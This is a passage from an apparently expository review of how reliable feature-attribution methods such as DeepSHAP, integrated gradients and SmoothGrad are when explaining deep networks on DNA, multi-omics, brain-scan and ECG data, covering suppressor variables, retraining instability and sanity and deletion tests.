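- Cosine similarity compares the map with the planted motifs as a whole and equals 1 if they have the same shape.
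- AUROC is the probability that a random letter inside a motif has a higher attribution than a random letter outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- AUPR measures how well the map finds the motif letters without including too many others.

The correction consistently improved recovery for plain gradients, integrated gradients and expected gradients. To see how common the problem was, Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between each gradient and the directions that real DNA changes can take. At 30 degrees, the meaningless part is half as long as the gradient. The angle exceeded 30 degrees at 20% to 40% of the positions in a typical map, and exceeded 60 degrees at 5% to 15%.

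These results do not apply equally to every Shapley method. Majdandzic and colleagues did not test DeepSHAP. For expected gradients, the result depends on how the program combines the four numbers at each position. If it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the sequence and a real DNA reference, then adds the four products, the meaningless part cancels because, where the two sequences differ, the difference is 1 for one letter and −1 for another. The meaningless part does not cancel if the reference consists of zeros, or if the researcher keeps only the gradient for the letter that is present, as Majdandzic and colleagues did when calculating AUROC and AUPR. In silico mutagenesis avoids the problem because it only runs the network on valid sequences. Exact Shapley values also avoid it if the players are whole positions and the background consists of real sequences.

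The correction also does not remove other kinds of noise. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, point out that a network can predict unseen sequences well even if small changes to the input change its output erratically. Its gradients are then also unstable in directions that real DNA can take.

### Suppressor variables

Even an explanation free of noise can credit a feature that has no connection with the disease. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and their colleagues have studied this problem through suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature.

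*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker rises with a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. In a simple version with made-up numbers, the marker $x_1$ is the sum of a disease signal (1 if the patient is ill, −1 if healthy) and a sex difference $x_2$ (1 for men, −1 for women). Half of each sex is ill.

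Sex alone does not predict illness. A marker value of 0 alone cannot distinguish an ill woman from a healthy man. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ removes the sex difference and diagnoses everyone correctly. The table gives the attributions of the marker and sex, in that order.

| Patient | Marker | Sex | Output | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill man | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
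| Ill woman | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Healthy man | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| Healthy woman | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

For the ill woman, the marginal method attributes her prediction entirely to sex. This is faithful to the model, because her marker level is exactly average and counts as high only for a woman. But a doctor might wrongly conclude that women are at higher risk of the disease. A bar chart of average absolute attributions would not help, because the marker and sex would have bars of equal length.

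Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case in which both features contain normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the marginal Shapley values for the best linear model are

$$\phi_1 = \alpha x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}\, x_2,$$

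where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor. The suppressor $x_2$ gets no credit only if $c = 0$, when it is useless for removing noise. Its weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Conditional Shapley values and integrated gradients also credit the suppressor.

Deletion tests, which remove features and measure the loss of accuracy, would not reveal the problem either. Removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a deletion test would confirm that it is important. This is the correct result for a test of faithfulness, but it does not show whether the feature is related to the disease.

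A different value function can give the suppressor zero. Wilming and colleagues used $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. For each coalition of features, they multiplied each feature's weight in the full model by its correlation with the outcome and added up the products. Since sex is uncorrelated with the disease, it contributes nothing. However, these values describe the whole data set and cannot explain one patient's prediction. When they instead assumed a separately trained model for each coalition, the suppressor got credit again. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) accordingly lists Shapley values as a method whose treatment of suppressors may depend on the value function.

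In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extended the problem to a model that multiplies its inputs. Two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, determine the outcome, which is positive if they have the same sign. The model receives $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and the noise $x_3 = d$, so the best score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. KernelSHAP gave substantial credit to $x_3$.

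Their correction, PatternLocal, starts with the weighted sum of features, $\tilde{y}$, that a method such as KernelSHAP fits for one patient. It then replaces each feature's weight with

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y})},$$

calculated from the training data, with more weight on similar patients. In the example with the marker and sex, $\tilde{y}$ is the diagnosis itself. It does not vary with sex, so sex gets 0 and the marker gets 1. In tests on simulated images, PatternLocal gave more reliable explanations than the methods that Gjølbye and colleagues compared it with. It does need enough training examples that resemble the patient. Its values also hide something a doctor may need to know, namely that the model cannot interpret the marker correctly if somebody enters the wrong sex.

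Whether it is an error to credit a suppressor depends on how one defines an important feature. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the outcome. This definition works well for sex in the example, but it is too strict if a researcher checks features one at a time. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with the outcome by itself, although they carry the two signals that determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems need a clearer definition.

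### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Haufe's group also created a test with more realistic medical images. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to brain scans from about 1,000 healthy young adults. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots linked to ageing and dementia. Each image contained three to five lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the networks learned to tell the two types of image apart. The background is real brain tissue, so pixels outside the lesions could act as suppressors by helping a network subtract the tissue from the lesion.

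To score a map, Oliveira and colleagues counted the pixels in the lesions and selected the same number of pixels with the largest attributions. The score is the share of the selected pixels that fall inside the lesions. For example, if the lesions cover 300 pixels and 240 of the top 300 are inside them, the score is 0.8.

The researchers started with networks already trained either to recognise everyday photographs or to tell women's brain scans from men's, and retrained different numbers of layers on the lesions. All networks except those with the least retraining classified more than 90% of the images correctly. The explanation methods included DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. Their maps scored very differently for the same network, even on images it had classified correctly. The scores also depended on the earlier task and the number of layers retrained, and differences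 in classification accuracy did not fully explain this.

Most maps highlighted most of the lesions, but generally not all. These maps may still be accurate explanations, because all the lesions in an image have the same shape type and a network could classify the image from just one or two. The network might also rely mainly on the lesions' edges, which show whether they are round, whereas a map must highlight the whole lesion to score well. Comparing several methods on the same network partly avoids this problem, but the method with the highest score is not necessarily the most faithful.

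The choice of baseline also matters here. Oliveira and colleagues used a black image for all three methods. Bright pixels differ most from black, which tends to increase their attributions and may have made the bright lesions easier to find. With a single baseline, GradientSHAP loses its main advantage over integrated gradients. The results may be quite different for dark abnormalities or with real scans as the baseline.

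### Averaging over many models

Correlated genes are another problem. In the earlier example, one network relied on the causal gene A and another on gene B, which was perfectly correlated with A. In real data the correlation is rarely perfect, so A may predict the disease slightly better. Suppose that 70 out of 100 networks rely on A and 30 on B, and that each gives an attribution of 0.30 to the gene it relies on and 0 to the other. A researcher who explains only one network has a 30% chance of picking the wrong gene. Averaged over all 100 networks, A gets 0.21 and B gets 0.09, so the causal gene ranks first.

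In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug responses via ensembles of explainable machine-learning models*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2023) simulated data with correlated gene activity and found that averaging explanations over many models improved recovery of the genes that determined the outcome. They then explained ensembles of boosted trees to study how leukaemia samples respond to combinations of drugs, so their biological findings are not direct evidence about explanations of deep networks.

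For real DNA, where they did not know which letters mattered, Majdandzic and colleagues averaged the gradient maps of 50 networks and treated the result as a substitute for the right answer. The average is probably less noisy than a single map, but averaging cannot remove a misleading attribution that every accurate model shares. In the example with the blood marker, any network that diagnoses all the patients correctly has to use sex, so an average over 1,000 such networks would still give sex credit for the ill woman's diagnosis.

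## Retraining the model and explaining it again

Averaging over many networks only helps if their explanations differ. A researcher can measure how much they differ by training the same network several times on the same data from different random starting weights, computing the attributions for each run, and comparing how they rank the input features. The biology stays the same between runs, so a ranking that describes it should stay much the same too. The test works for any kind of input, from proteins to heart traces, and doesn't require knowing the correct ranking in advance.

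Few researchers retrain a model and explain it again. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) reviewed 25 models whose internal units represent genes or biological pathways, and found only one that its developers had trained repeatedly.

A fair comparison uses the same patients and the same background data for every run. In an experiment with tree-based models, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that the order of 37% of feature pairs was unstable when each model had its own split into training and test data, compared with 23% when all models shared one split.

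### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings agree on which of two features ranks higher. It equals 1 if they agree on every pair of features, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and is close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. However, a swap between ranks 1 and 2 counts no more than a swap between ranks 350 and 351, even though the latter hardly matters to somebody looking for biomarkers.

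Weighted Kendall's tau gives more weight to pairs near the top. In the version that *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favours, and that the software library SciPy computes by default, it is

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i} + \frac{1}{r_j}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the rankings put features $i$ and $j$ in the same order and −1 if they don't, and $r_i$ is the rank of feature $i$, with 1 at the top. With four features, swapping either the top two or the bottom two lowers ordinary tau from 1 to 0.67. Weighted tau falls to 0.52 when the top two are swapped, but only to 0.81 when the bottom two are.

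With many features, even weighted tau can make two rankings look more similar than they are for practical purposes. Reversing the top ten in a ranking of 351 molecules would still give a weighted tau of 0.98, because each of the ten would still rank above the other 341.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine, with models that use 47 features to predict how goods travel. SHAP rankings from different types of model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because most features had little importance in all of them. The lists of the top five features overlapped much less, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.44. Jaccard similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists of five that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. When the researchers retrained a plain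 neural network from different random seeds, its top-five lists had an average similarity of only 0.38.

### Influenza in lung cells

In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) applied the retraining test to human lung cells infected with influenza in the laboratory. One data set has 60 samples, half infected with the H1N1 strain from the 2009 pandemic. The other has 115 samples after processing, either uninfected or infected with one of three versions of an H7N9 virus. The data give the levels of proteins, lipids (fats) and metabolites (small molecules from the cell's chemistry) in each sample, covering 2,507 molecules in the first data set and 2,849 in the second. With so many more molecules than samples, many different combinations of molecules can separate the classes.

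The network has a separate branch with two hidden layers for each kind of molecule. It averages the branches' outputs or joins them end to end, then passes the result through a final hidden layer. Claborne and colleagues trained the network ten times for each setting. The runs differed in their starting weights and in dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The researchers computed attributions with DeepSHAP and ranked the molecules by their average absolute attribution.

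The ranks varied more than the researchers had expected. Even the eight molecules with the best average ranks were sometimes in the top 1% of the 351 molecules and sometimes near the middle. Some molecules that ranked among the most important in one run fell below the median in another. Other molecules usually ranked very low but occasionally came near the top, so a researcher who had trained only one network might have picked one of them as a biomarker.

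### Adding irrelevant features

Claborne and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant measurements disturb the ranking. In the H1N1 data on proteins and metabolites, they added columns of random numbers to the 120 metabolites. The published paper gives the largest number of added columns as 40,000 in one place and 4,000 in another. The smaller number is almost certainly right. It also appears in the preprint that Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) posted a year earlier, and it fits the layer sizes. When the researchers enlarged the metabolite branch to match its input, its layers grew from 64 units to 375, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs. By the same rule, 40,000 added columns would have required about 1,170 units.

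As the researchers added more noise, the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original less. Important metabolites fell in the overall ranking, but their ranks among the metabolites alone varied about as much as before. The number of irrelevant molecules a laboratory measures can therefore affect whether metabolites or proteins look more important. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the researchers left the layer sizes unchanged, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

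They tried to fix the problem by enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as they added noise. When the protein branch started with 128 units per layer, resizing made the rankings much more stable but the networks less accurate. By the last step, the protein branch had only 21 units per layer, which may have been too few for it to learn what it needed. When the branch started with 512 units per layer, the rankings were more stable in the networks whose layers were left unchanged. Resizing the layers therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem.

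### Different molecules, similar accuracy

Claborne and colleagues trained random forests on the top-ranked 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of molecules to see whether these molecules were still useful for prediction. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Averaged" and "joined" refer to how the original network combined its branches.

| Molecules kept | H1N1, averaged | H1N1, joined | H7N9, averaged | H7N9, joined |
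|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Top 75% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Top 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Top 25% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The forests mostly kept their accuracy, although different runs selected different molecules. The 0.92 for the top 75% is odd, because that selection includes the top 10%, which did better. It may be due to chance, since the H1N1 data leave fewer than 20 samples for testing.

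The forests' accuracy is weak evidence that DeepSHAP found the right molecules. The top 10% contains about 250 molecules, and an infection changes the levels of many molecules in a cell. A random selection of 250 might have done nearly as well, but the researchers compared their selections only with the full set.

The differences between runs would matter less if the highly ranked molecules were only replaced by others with the same role, such as neighbouring proteins in an immune pathway. A biologist would then reach the same conclusion from each run. Claborne and colleagues checked this on the H1N1 data using the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. For each run, they looked for functions that were especially common among the highly ranked molecules. The top ten functions also tended to differ between runs, so a biologist could have reached a different conclusion about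 the infection from each one. The real disagreement may be smaller, because the catalogue contains many overlapping entries and related processes could appear under different names in different runs.

Each DeepSHAP explanation can still be faithful to its own network, as with the earlier networks that relied on gene A and gene B. But if the ranking depends on the random starting weights, a single run cannot establish which molecules matter in the infection. The problem is probably common in other fields too. Nagai and colleagues note that in research on gene regulation, searches over network designs and training settings routinely produce several models with similar accuracy.

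### Separating the model from the method

Some of the variation between runs may come from the explanation method instead of the networks. To measure this, a researcher can keep one trained network and rerun only the explanation, with a new random sample of background data each time. If the rankings change, a larger background sample or more computation should help. If they stay the same for one network but differ between networks, more computation won't remove the differences.

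DeepSHAP can give different attributions to two networks with identical outputs. Applying a method that uses only the outputs, such as Shapley sampling, to both networks would reveal such cases, but rerunning DeepSHAP on one network would not.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the random seeds for training and for the explanation separately. They applied KernelSHAP with 100 background examples to models that included neural networks and decision trees. On the smaller data sets, including a diabetes data set of 392 people, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning KernelSHAP did. On two data sets with about 45,000 people each, rerunning KernelSHAP changed them more. This makes sense because networks trained on more data differ less from one another, while a sample of 100 background examples is just as noisy as before. The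 researchers could not fully control KernelSHAP's random choice of coalitions, so the variation they measured between KernelSHAP runs does not come only from the choice of background examples.

For one type of neural network, Hwang and colleagues also reran KernelSHAP to check how often each person's most important feature stayed the same. It did at least about 96% of the time on the diabetes data, but only 70% of the time on a large set of loan data. The explanation could change even when the network was confident in its prediction.

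Reducing the method's noise can introduce another error. Some users replace the background data with a few typical examples, which they find by grouping similar people. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, this made the explanations much more repeatable. But on the loan data, the top three features often differed from those that the full background gave, and they differed more often than with a random sample of background examples. This happened because the attributions depend on a comparison with the background data, and the summary had slightly changed that comparison.

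Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, made a similar comparison with much more biological data. They trained networks on the activity of 19,241 genes in 27,417 samples to recognise 82 types of normal and cancerous tissue. Accuracy was typically above 97%. They applied eight explanation methods, including DeepSHAP, five times to the same network and once to each of five networks. For networks with one hidden layer, the gene rankings agreed poorly both between repeated runs on the same network and between different networks.

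Zhao and colleagues' experiment overstates the noise that a user would normally see when explaining a single network repeatedly. They left dropout switched on while computing the explanations, so each rerun explained a slightly different network. With dropout off and the same reference data, DeepSHAP gives the same answer every time.

### Larger data sets and other designs

Attributions still differ between networks trained on a large data set. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained ten networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. For the median variant, the standard deviation of the GradientSHAP attribution across the ten networks was 45% of its average. Most of the variants probably have little effect on height, and the median mainly describes those. Attributions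 for the few variants with large effects could be more stable.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET, a network that predicts from a prostate tumour's mutations whether the cancer has spread. Its developers had used DeepLIFT to score the importance of its hidden units, which represent genes and pathways. After 50 new training runs with similar accuracy, many units had scores close to the published ones, but others did not. In the last two layers, the unit with the highest published score usually came second. Scores were far less stable for DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the scores from pairs of training runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some runs almost exactly reversed the results of others.

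The stability of a model's rankings seems to depend partly on its design. In *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 20 methods for finding biomarkers, 12 of which use deep learning. They trained each method on five overlapping portions of the patient data and compared the resulting rankings. Deep-learning methods were among both the most and the least stable. DeePathNet and DeepKEGG, which both build knowledge of biological pathways into the network, found known biomarkers most often and had fairly stable rankings. Because each training run used a different portion of the patient data, these results don't show how much of the instability came from the random start.

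### Reporting and averaging many runs

Claborne and colleagues recommend training several networks, looking at how each molecule's rank varies, and perhaps combining the scores. An average alone can hide important differences, because a molecule with an attribution of 0.10 in each of ten runs has the same average as one with 1.00 in a single run and zero in the other nine. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature is among the top few. A statement such as "in the top 20 in nine runs out of ten" is easy to understand and would distinguish these two molecules.

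Averaging explanations over retrained models makes rankings more repeatable. On simulated data, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that averages over about 25 models varied by around 1%. When Zhao and colleagues averaged over their simple networks, the averages shared more than 90% of their top 100 genes for most methods. They drew up to 20 networks for each average from a pool of 60 and compared at least four averages. With 20 networks in each, some networks must have been in more than one average, which would have raised the agreement somewhat.

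High agreement between averages is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the attributions from any two networks have a correlation of $r$, and each network's attributions vary equally widely. If a researcher averages over two separate groups of $n$ networks, the correlation between the averages is

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $n = 20$, the correlation between the averages is 0.83. The averages agree well even though the individual networks have little in common, because averaging cancels each network's peculiarities and keeps what the networks share. That shared part could be the biology, as it was in Janizek and colleagues' simulations, but it could also be a shortcut.

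Zhao and colleagues' results show that averaging can be useful for simple networks but can fail for convolutional networks, which treat the gene activities as an image. For the simple networks, about 70% of the top genes for liver samples were tissue-specific, meaning especially active in particular tissues, and their functions suited the liver. Averaging also made the convolutional networks' rankings more repeatable, but the top 100 genes did not overlap with those from individual networks. Fewer than 10% were tissue-specific, and the researchers found no biological function that was unusually common among them.

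A ranking can be repeatable even when there is nothing to learn. Esser-Skala and Fortelny randomly shuffled P-NET's labels so that they had no connection to the patients' tumours. The retrained networks predicted no better than chance, but their importance scores still agreed from run to run. Highly connected units tended to get high scores whatever the data.

To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted the scores they got with shuffled labels from the real ones. The androgen receptor, which plays a central role in prostate cancer, still had a high score. TP53, a gene with many functions, fell below zero. The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. Correlations between the scores for four types of cancer fell from between 0.55 and 0.83 to between −0.02 and 0.47. However, a well-connected gene can also be important in the disease, and subtracting its score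 from the shuffled data might hide that. They found this bias in hidden units, but shuffling the labels would be a useful check for ordinary input features too.

### Choosing a network with consistent maps

Instead of averaging, a researcher could look for the network with the clearest explanations. Peter Koo's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory developed this approach for DNA. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, reasoned that real motifs should recur in the attribution maps of many sequences, while noise should not. In each map, they took the letters with the highest 10% of attributions and counted the six-letter strings in those stretches. They then compared these counts with the counts for the whole sequences:

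$$D = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of string $k$ in the highlighted stretches, and $q_k$ is its share in the whole sequences. $D$ is close to zero if a network highlights letters at random, because the two shares are then similar, and large if it keeps highlighting the same motifs. Majdandzic and colleagues also developed a second score, based on the attributions themselves.

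They tested both scores on 327 networks with an AUROC of at least 0.97 on simulated DNA. A network's accuracy did not indicate how clearly its maps showed the planted motifs, but networks with higher consistency scores generally had clearer maps. They also examined 26 networks that predict how accessible real DNA is to proteins. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps, so a researcher might accept slightly lower accuracy to get a clearer explanation. For the real DNA, they could only judge by eye whether the maps showed known motifs. They mainly used plain gradients, although integrated gradients led to similar conclusions on the simulated data.

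These scores compare maps of different sequences from the same network, so two networks could both score well while relying on different motifs. Only a comparison between the networks would reveal this. Majdandzic and colleagues also point out that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. Choosing the network with the highest score could therefore mean choosing one that has missed motifs the others learned.

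## Testing heat maps of electrocardiogram models by altering the model and the input

Even if a network's maps are consistent, they may not reflect how it makes its predictions. Researchers can check this by altering either the network or its input. In a weight randomisation test, they replace the learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. In a deletion test, they remove the parts of the input that the map highlights and see whether the prediction changes. Neither test requires knowing the right explanation in advance.

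Several groups have applied these tests to electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. A normal heartbeat appears as a small P wave when the upper chambers activate, a tall, narrow QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave when the lower chambers recover. Many heart conditions change these waves in ways doctors recognize, so a heat map can easily look plausible even when it is unfaithful to the model.

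### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight randomisation test for image networks. They randomised a trained network's weights one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared each new heat map with the original. Randomising every layer erased all its learning, so a map that still looked the same could not have been explaining what the network had learned.

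Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's late layers, passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines objects.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. A bird in the original map was still recognisable by eye after they had randomised much of the network, because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which keeps the picture visible in the map. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports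 that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP maps also change when the weights of an image network are randomised.

Passing the test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. A method that gave every attribution the wrong sign would pass as easily as the correct method. The test also tends to favour noisy methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that even random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common.

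Even a good method can produce heat maps that stay partly similar after randomisation. If the early layers of an ECG network ignore the T wave, randomising only the later layers cannot make the output depend on it. The T wave's Shapley value is then zero before and after, so the two maps should partly agree. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues found that randomising a single layer of such a network could leave its outputs much the same. The test result also depends on the task and the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

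### Deleting what the map highlights

In a deletion test, the researcher removes the data points with the highest attributions first and measures how quickly the prediction gets worse. If the map is faithful, the prediction should get worse faster than when points are removed at random. As with a value function, the researcher must choose what values to put in place of the removed points.

Filling in a deleted segment may produce a trace unlike any ECG in the training data. If a flat line replaces the QRS complex, the model's output may change because the trace is unfamiliar, and not only because evidence is missing. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) avoids deletion tests for this reason and instead compares ECG heat maps with the regions that diagnostic guidelines describe. Masking can also make deletion tests on DNA unreliable.

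How a test alters the input can also determine which explanation method scores best. Consider the model $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ for an input with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 5 for $x_1$ and by 3 for $x_2$, so the best ranking puts $x_1$ first. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give this ranking. But adding the same random noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for $x_2$ as for $x_1$, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first, as plain gradients do.

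In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens for linear models in general. Filling with zeros favours integrated gradients, and adding noise favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. For a large image network, the ranking of more than 15 methods changed with the filling rule.

The shape of the deleted region also affects the results. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each photograph in a set of bird pictures and retrained the network on the rest. Accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered random pixels but only 28% when they deleted one random rectangle. In a version of the test without retraining, blurring the attribution maps improved their scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network.

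The gap left by removing part of an input can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. After the object is removed, a retrained network can still classify the picture correctly from the position of the gap. Rong and colleagues therefore fill each gap with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to detect.

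Finally, a deletion test can miss evidence that consists of the absence of a feature. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, the ECG has no normal P waves. If a map highlights the flat stretch where the P wave should be, replacing that stretch with a straight line changes almost nothing, so a faithful map could get a poor score. Other diagnoses would be less affected. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports that the effect of deletion can differ substantially between the classes a network predicts.

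### Twelve methods and 90 networks

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran both tests and also compared heat maps between methods and between networks. They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. For each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction), they trained ten networks from different random starting weights, 90 in total.

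Each network received a single averaged heartbeat seen from eight angles, called leads. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. However, an averaged beat largely leaves out the time between beats, which defines a slow or fast heart rate, so it is hard to say what a correct map would look like for those two diagnoses.

The researchers explained predictions for 1,351 test ECGs with 12 methods. Six compare the ECG with a baseline or background: Shapley sampling, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients, expected gradients, and a version of integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. The other six are Saliency (the size of the plain gradient), SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the previous two.

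In the first experiment, Arends and colleagues compared maps from different methods for the same network and the same ECG. The baseline-dependent methods formed a fairly coherent group, but their correlations ranged from 0.34 for DeepSHAP to 0.96 between expected gradients and noise-averaged integrated gradients. The 0.96 confirms little, because these two methods do almost the same calculation. Arends and colleagues suggest that DeepSHAP may be less stable or less suited to ECGs than the other baseline-dependent methods. Its low correlation could also come from a difference in background data, which would change what the attributions measure. Correlations between families of methods were low throughout.

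The second experiment compared maps from the ten networks for each diagnosis. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. The researchers name two exceptions, SmoothGrad at 0.82 and Guided Grad-CAM at 0.29, neither of which is based on Shapley values. Averaged over all methods, the correlation varied little between diagnoses, from 0.54 to 0.62.

Arends and colleagues consider this variation a failure, on the principle that equivalent networks should get similar attributions. But the principle applies to networks that give the same output for every possible input, and ten networks with similar accuracy may not do so. All eight leads record the same heartbeat, so the networks could rely on different leads, and their maps could then differ and still be faithful, as with genes A and B. Averaging maps over retrained networks would also reduce the variation. With a correlation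 of about 0.5 between individual maps, the formula for such averages gives a correlation of 0.91 between maps averaged over two separate groups of ten networks.

The third experiment was a weight randomisation test, and the fourth was a deletion test. For the deletion test, the researchers removed the 1% of data points with the largest absolute attributions, repeated this until they had altered 30% of the ECG, and filled the gaps much as Rong and colleagues recommend. The table shows the results. A lower AUROC after deletion means the method found points that mattered more to the network.

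| Method | Correlation after full randomisation | AUROC after deleting 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Above zero | About 0.50 |
| Saliency | Above zero | About 0.65 |
| DeepSHAP | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | Near zero | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | Near zero, except Guided Backpropagation | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | Near zero | 0.92 |

### What the results mean for Shapley-based methods

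Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are unsuitable for critical uses such as healthcare, partly because some maps do not fully depend on what the network has learned. This criticism applies to Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation. When the network was randomised, the maps from Shapley sampling, DeepSHAP, expected gradients and integrated gradients lost nearly all their similarity to the originals, as they should. To save computing time, the researchers randomised only the network that detects atrial fibrillation, so the result may not hold for the other eight diagnoses.

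Even the three methods that kept some correlation after randomisation may have failed less seriously than it seems. The networks use skip connections, which can legitimately preserve part of a map. Saliency also shows only the size of each gradient, so randomisation cannot lower the correlation by scrambling the signs, as it did for integrated gradients in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

SmoothGrad had the most consistent maps and did best in the deletion test, but it was also one of the three methods whose maps stayed similar when the model's weights were randomised. Its consistency is not necessarily a strength, since maps that depend less on the learned weights vary less between networks. Its deletion result may be partly due to the noise added by the filling rule. Neighbouring points on these ECGs are only two milliseconds apart, so interpolation almost restores an isolated deleted point,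 and the main change is the added noise. As in the two-feature example, noise changes the model's output most where the gradient is steepest, and SmoothGrad and Saliency highlight those points.

DeepSHAP does not have this built-in advantage, so its result is better evidence that it finds points the network uses. It achieved this result despite agreeing poorly with related methods, which shows that agreement between methods is a poor guide to faithfulness.

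For most of the other methods, it is hard to judge whether an AUROC of 0.75 is good, because the published comparison has no curve for deleting random points. Adding noise to 30% of an ECG could lower accuracy wherever the noise falls.

Arends and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly faithful heat map does not show which property of the highlighted segment the network used. If a map highlights the T wave, for example, a doctor cannot tell whether the network used the wave's height, its shape or the time since the QRS complex.

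### Why another ECG study favoured Grad-CAM

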